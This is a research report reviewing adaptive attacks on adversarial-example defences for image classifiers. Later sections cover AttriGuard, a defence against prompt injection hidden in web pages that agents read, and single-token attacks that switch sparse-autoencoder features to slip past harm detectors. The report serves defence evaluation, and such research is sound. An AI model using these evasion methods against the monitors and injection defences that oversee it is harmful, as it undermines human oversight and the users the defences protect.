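Most removal defences have no proof that they work, so the evidence for them is only as good as the attacks used to test them. Many of those attacks were static, meaning the attacker ignored the defence. Often, researchers optimised a perturbation on the undefended model and then tried it on the defended one. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the defended model.

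Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that the attacker has the easier task, because one successful attack breaks a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack works.

### What a static test misses

An attacker who knows which features the defence removes can use the remaining ones, as some attackers did against the defence that zeroes a vision-language model's critical image tokens. Removing features can also make the model easier to attack, as in the earlier linear example.

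The attacker can also influence which features the defence removes. Suppose a defence gives each feature a suspicion score and deletes the one with the highest score. The attack works through feature A, which scores 8. If the attacker can raise the score of a harmless feature, B, to 9, the defence deletes B and keeps A. If B was evidence for the right answer, deleting it also makes a wrong answer more likely.

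A defence may also stop an attack merely by hiding the gradient, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, a classifier might label an image "cat" whenever its score is above zero, and raising one pixel by 0.1 might lower the score from 5 to −5. An attacker can use the gradient to work out that raising the pixel lowers the score. If a defence rounds the score to a whole number, the gradient becomes zero almost everywhere and PGD can't use it to choose how to change the pixel, but raising the pixel by 0.1 still changes the label.

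Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence can spoil the gradient. It may contain a step whose output jumps suddenly, it may behave randomly, or it may run such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Removal defences are prone to the first two. They usually either keep or delete a feature, so the output jumps whenever the ranking of features changes, and some choose the features at random.

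### Deleting neurons at random

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven hid the gradient, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

One of the seven was stochastic activation pruning. It sets random neurons in each layer to zero, with odds that depend on how active each neuron is, and scales up the rest. The original tests used only attacks that take a single gradient step. That step follows the gradient for one random set of neurons, but the network uses a different set the next time it runs.

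An attack that accounted for the randomness reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with an L-infinity limit of 0.015, and to 0% with a limit of 0.031. Even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the network ten times out of ten, accuracy at the 0.031 limit was below 10%.

Another of the seven defences transformed ImageNet pictures before classifying them, in one case by dropping random pixels and filling in the gaps. The strongest versions kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests, but the new attack reduced this to 0%. Randomised ablation also deletes random pixels, but its guarantee doesn't cover dense attacks like these.

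### Keeping only the most active neurons

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 newer defences and greatly reduced the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all the developers had already tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but they had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

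One of the 13 was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. If a layer contains the values 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0 and k is 1, only the 5.0 is kept. If the second value rises to 5.1, it is kept instead, and everything later in the network changes abruptly. The developers wanted this effect because it makes the gradient useless to an attacker.

Tramèr and colleagues retested two CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 networks from the original paper, using the same perturbation limit of 8/255. Both networks kept the top 10% of values in each layer.

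| Network with k-winners-take-all | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy after re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The first tests ran PGD for only 20 to 40 steps. With 400 steps, PGD still made no steady progress and seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. The successful attack didn't depend on the gradient at a single point.

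In the second row, adding k-winners-take-all to adversarial training removed almost all of the training's benefit, since adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy at nearly the same limit in Athalye and colleagues' tests. Adversarial training only teaches a network to resist the attacks used in training. If the defence prevents those attacks from finding good adversarial examples, the network never learns to withstand such examples.

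### Recovering a picture from its strongest frequencies

The sparse Fourier defence is meant for attacks that change a few pixels. It comes from Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, and relies on the fact that a few frequencies are enough to describe most of a natural picture. The defence tries to split an attacked picture into a clean part with few frequencies and an altered part with few pixels. It repeats two steps:

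1. Subtract the current estimate of the alterations from the picture and keep the k strongest frequencies of what is left.
2. Subtract the picture those frequencies describe from the attacked one, and keep the t largest differences as the new estimate of the alterations.

A network trained on pictures with only k frequencies then labels the result. Bafna and colleagues used 40 frequencies for handwritten digits and 35 for small pictures of clothing. These are the accuracies they reported:

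| Pictures | Attack | Clean | Attacked | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | JSMA, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Clothing | Carlini and Wagner | 87.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| Digits | Carlini and Wagner | 99.0% | 0% | 72.8% |

For the Carlini and Wagner attacks, the defence used the number of pixels the attacker had changed in each picture, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Bafna and colleagues also proved that the recovered frequencies are close to the true ones, whichever t pixels the attacker alters. But this doesn't guarantee that the network will label the recovered picture correctly, because a small error in the picture could still fool the network. They recognised that an attacker might design such an error, and suggested starting the recovery from random values to prevent it. They didn't use random values in their experiments, because existing attacks weren't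 designed against their defence.

When Tramèr and colleagues included the recovery step in the attack, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for a network with no defence, so the defence gave essentially no protection. They had been suspicious because the original paper claimed over 75% accuracy on digits with 55 altered pixels, although changing 25 can be enough to make a person read a digit differently.

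### Defences that adjust to each input

Some defences, such as Ozfatura and colleagues' search for false activations, run a new optimisation for every input. These defences are hard to test because an attacker has to anticipate the result of that optimisation.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested nine such defenses on CIFAR-10. Most alter the image before classifying it, and a few alter the network or its activations. The table shows five of the nine, with a perturbation limit of 2/255 for the first row and 8/255 for the others.

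| What the defence does | First reported | Re-tested | Same model without it | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the activations in each layer | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Adds a layer meant to damp disturbances | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Alters the picture to make the model more confident | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Alters the picture using a second, self-supervised task | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
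| Cleans the picture with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

The defence in the first row is the most similar to those in this report, but it repairs features instead of deleting them. It compares each layer's activations with patterns typical of clean pictures and adds corrections to bring them closer. The network did slightly better with this defence than with none, but still misclassified more than 94% of the attacked pictures.

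All nine original papers overestimated their defence's robustness. Four of the defences, including the one that adds a layer, made a robust model less robust. Its original evaluation used AutoAttack to attack the model without the layer, then tested the resulting pictures on the defended model. But AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails, so most of those pictures were unchanged. In Croce and colleagues' version of this test, the defended model scored 60.9%, but it scored 52.2% when every picture was perturbed.

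Channel-wise activation suppression, or CAS, was not among the nine, but it gave almost no benefit under AutoAttack in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

### Keeping only one class's neurons

Defenders have since taken these criticisms into account. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, began with five adversarially trained networks and measured how attacks changed the activity of the neurons most important to each class. Successful attacks lowered the activity of the right class's neurons by 33% on average and raised that of the wrong class's neurons by about as much. The average activity of all other neurons changed by less than 1%, although increases and decreases could have cancelled out.

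Their defence tries to prevent this shift by removing the wrong class's neurons. It first ranks the neurons in a late layer by their importance to each class, for example by zeroing each neuron in turn and measuring how far the class's score falls. It then runs the network twice on every picture. The first run guesses the class, and the second keeps only the neurons most important to that class. The defence keeps 50 of 512 or 640 neurons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 750 of 2,048 on ImageNet.

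The guess is an obvious target for an attacker, because a wrong guess makes the defence keep the wrong neurons. The defence adds a little random noise to the picture in the first run to make the guess harder to manipulate.

Kulkarni and Weng tested the defence with nine attacks and counted it as failing on a picture if any of them succeeded. Three of the attacks targeted the defended model directly. The other six used perturbations made for the model without the defence, which should make the first guess wrong. The table shows how many percentage points the defence added to robust accuracy.

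| Images and network | Gain under AutoAttack | Gain against the worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, both networks | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

These are averages over two or three versions of each model. The adaptive test removed from just over a third to about 70% of the defence's gain, but the defence still helped every model. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points and doubled the running time. Three earlier test-time defences gained at most half a point in the same test, and usually lost a little.

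The experiments also include a control that most of the studies in this report lack. For one Wide ResNet, Kulkarni and Weng compared the chosen neurons with random ones, with and without noise in the first run:

| Neurons kept | Noise | AutoAttack | Worst of nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 56.2% | 56.1% |
| A random 50 for each class | Yes | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| The most important 50 for each class | No | 58.6% | 56.1% |
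| The most important 50 for each class | Yes | 59.6% | 57.9% |

Removing random neurons gave no benefit, so the gain comes from choosing which neurons to remove. Without noise, the defence gained more than two points against AutoAttack, but attacks on the first guess eliminated that gain. This is direct evidence that an attacker can defeat a removal defence by manipulating its choice of features.

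Keeping only a random 50 of the 640 neurons also barely affected clean accuracy, which suggests that many neurons in the layer store much the same information. If so, an attacker could use many different neurons.

The remaining gain of one or two points is small but probably real. However, the developers of this defence chose all the adaptive attacks it was tested against, as did the developers of many of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. A new attack could lower the figures further.

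### Testing why an agent acts

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in recent adaptive evaluations, language-model defences that withstand fixed sets of attacks can fail badly when attackers optimise against them. The paper's own defence, also called AttriGuard, held up much better than its rivals in such a test.

AttriGuard protects agents, which are language models that use tools to do things such as send email or transfer money. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. Each time the agent proposes an action, AttriGuard rewrites everything the agent has read so that it sounds less like a command, without trying to find the hidden instructions. For example, it turns data that looks like computer code into ordinary prose, and "you should send the report" into a statement that the text recommends sending it. AttriGuard then has the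 agent choose again, with the same history of past actions, and blocks the proposed action if it doesn't reappear in some form.

AttriGuard applies attenuation to text. It avoids some of the usual loss in performance because the agent still works from the original documents, and AttriGuard uses the weakened ones only as a check. In a test with GPT-4.1-mini, agents completed 70.6% of ordinary tasks under AttriGuard and 61.8% when they worked from the weakened documents.

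AttriGuard stopped all the static attacks in the main benchmark. He and colleagues then chose 61 cases at random and gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each. These are the results for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive, 200 attempts | Adaptive, 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | 0% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 29.5% | 31.1% |
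| PIGuard | 4.9% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| MELON | 0% | 82.0% | 90.2% |

Three of the defences had perfect scores against static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them at rates ranging from 6.6% to 82.0%. With Llama 3.3 (70B), 9.8% of adaptive attacks on AttriGuard succeeded, compared with 24.6% for the next-best defence.

More attempts didn't help the attacker against AttriGuard, so the low success rate doesn't seem to result from stopping the attacker too soon. But the 6.6% rate is only four of 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The adaptive test also used a stronger rewriting setting than the main experiments, and with GPT-4.1-mini that setting lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by about three percentage points.

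All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. Visiting a website can look like a reasonable step in many tasks, so a mild suggestion was enough, and AttriGuard had no command to weaken. He et al. also left out cases in which the user tells the agent to follow whatever a document says, because the defence can't distinguish the attacker's wishes from the user's in those cases. They state that AttriGuard isn't provably robust.

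### Changing an SAE's features with one token

Several defences in this report use SAE features to detect attacks or choose what to suppress. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker can control such features in SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 by replacing or adding a single token.

In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 (9B), the attacker could switch more than 60% of the selected features on or off, and about 90% when the aim was only to switch them off. The attacker could also replace most of the active features at once, leaving only 20–30% of the original ones among the most active.

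The model's activations still seemed to capture the text's meaning. A probe trained to recognise a broad property, such as whether a prompt was harmful, had a miss rate at most 4.5 percentage points higher on the altered texts than on the originals. The activations must have changed somewhat, because the SAE computes its features from them, but those features changed far more than the property that the probe measured.

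A defence that checks for a particular harm feature could therefore miss a harmful prompt that the model still understands. But Li and colleagues measured only the features. To defeat such a defence, an attacker would need the same text to both hide the feature and jailbreak the model, which may be harder.

The attacker couldn't switch on the features that were least active on the original text, probably because many of them never become active on any input. Ordinary rewording was much less harmful than an optimised change. Replacing a word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features but never switched any of the selected features on or off.

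Li and colleagues suggest that their attacks could help researchers filter out unreliable features, and they don't conclude that SAEs are useless. They read the features at a single position, just after the text. An attacker might find it harder to fool a defence that combines many features over many tokens, as SAEgis does.

### Tests for a removal defence

A removal defence should pass these tests before anyone relies on it:

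- **Attack the whole system.** The attacker should know how the defence chooses features and be able to target that choice. If the defence is random, the attack should allow for many random draws.
- **Use several kinds of attack.** They should include perturbations made for the undefended model, and an input should count as broken if any attack succeeds.
- **Look for a hidden gradient.** Attacks with many steps should beat attacks with one, and attackers who can see inside the model should beat those who can't. A larger perturbation limit should help the attacker, and with no limit every attack should succeed. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that the gradient missed.
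- **Give the attacker more time.** The success rate should level off as the number of steps or attempts grows. A defence that only makes attacks slower hasn't made the model more robust.
- **Compare it with simpler alternatives.** The defended model should do better than the same model with no defence, and better than one that removes the same number of random features.
- **Use the same settings throughout.** The version that faces the adaptive attacks should also be the one whose clean accuracy and running time the developers report.
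- **Let other people try.** The developers should state exactly what the attacker may change and know, and release the code and the trained model.
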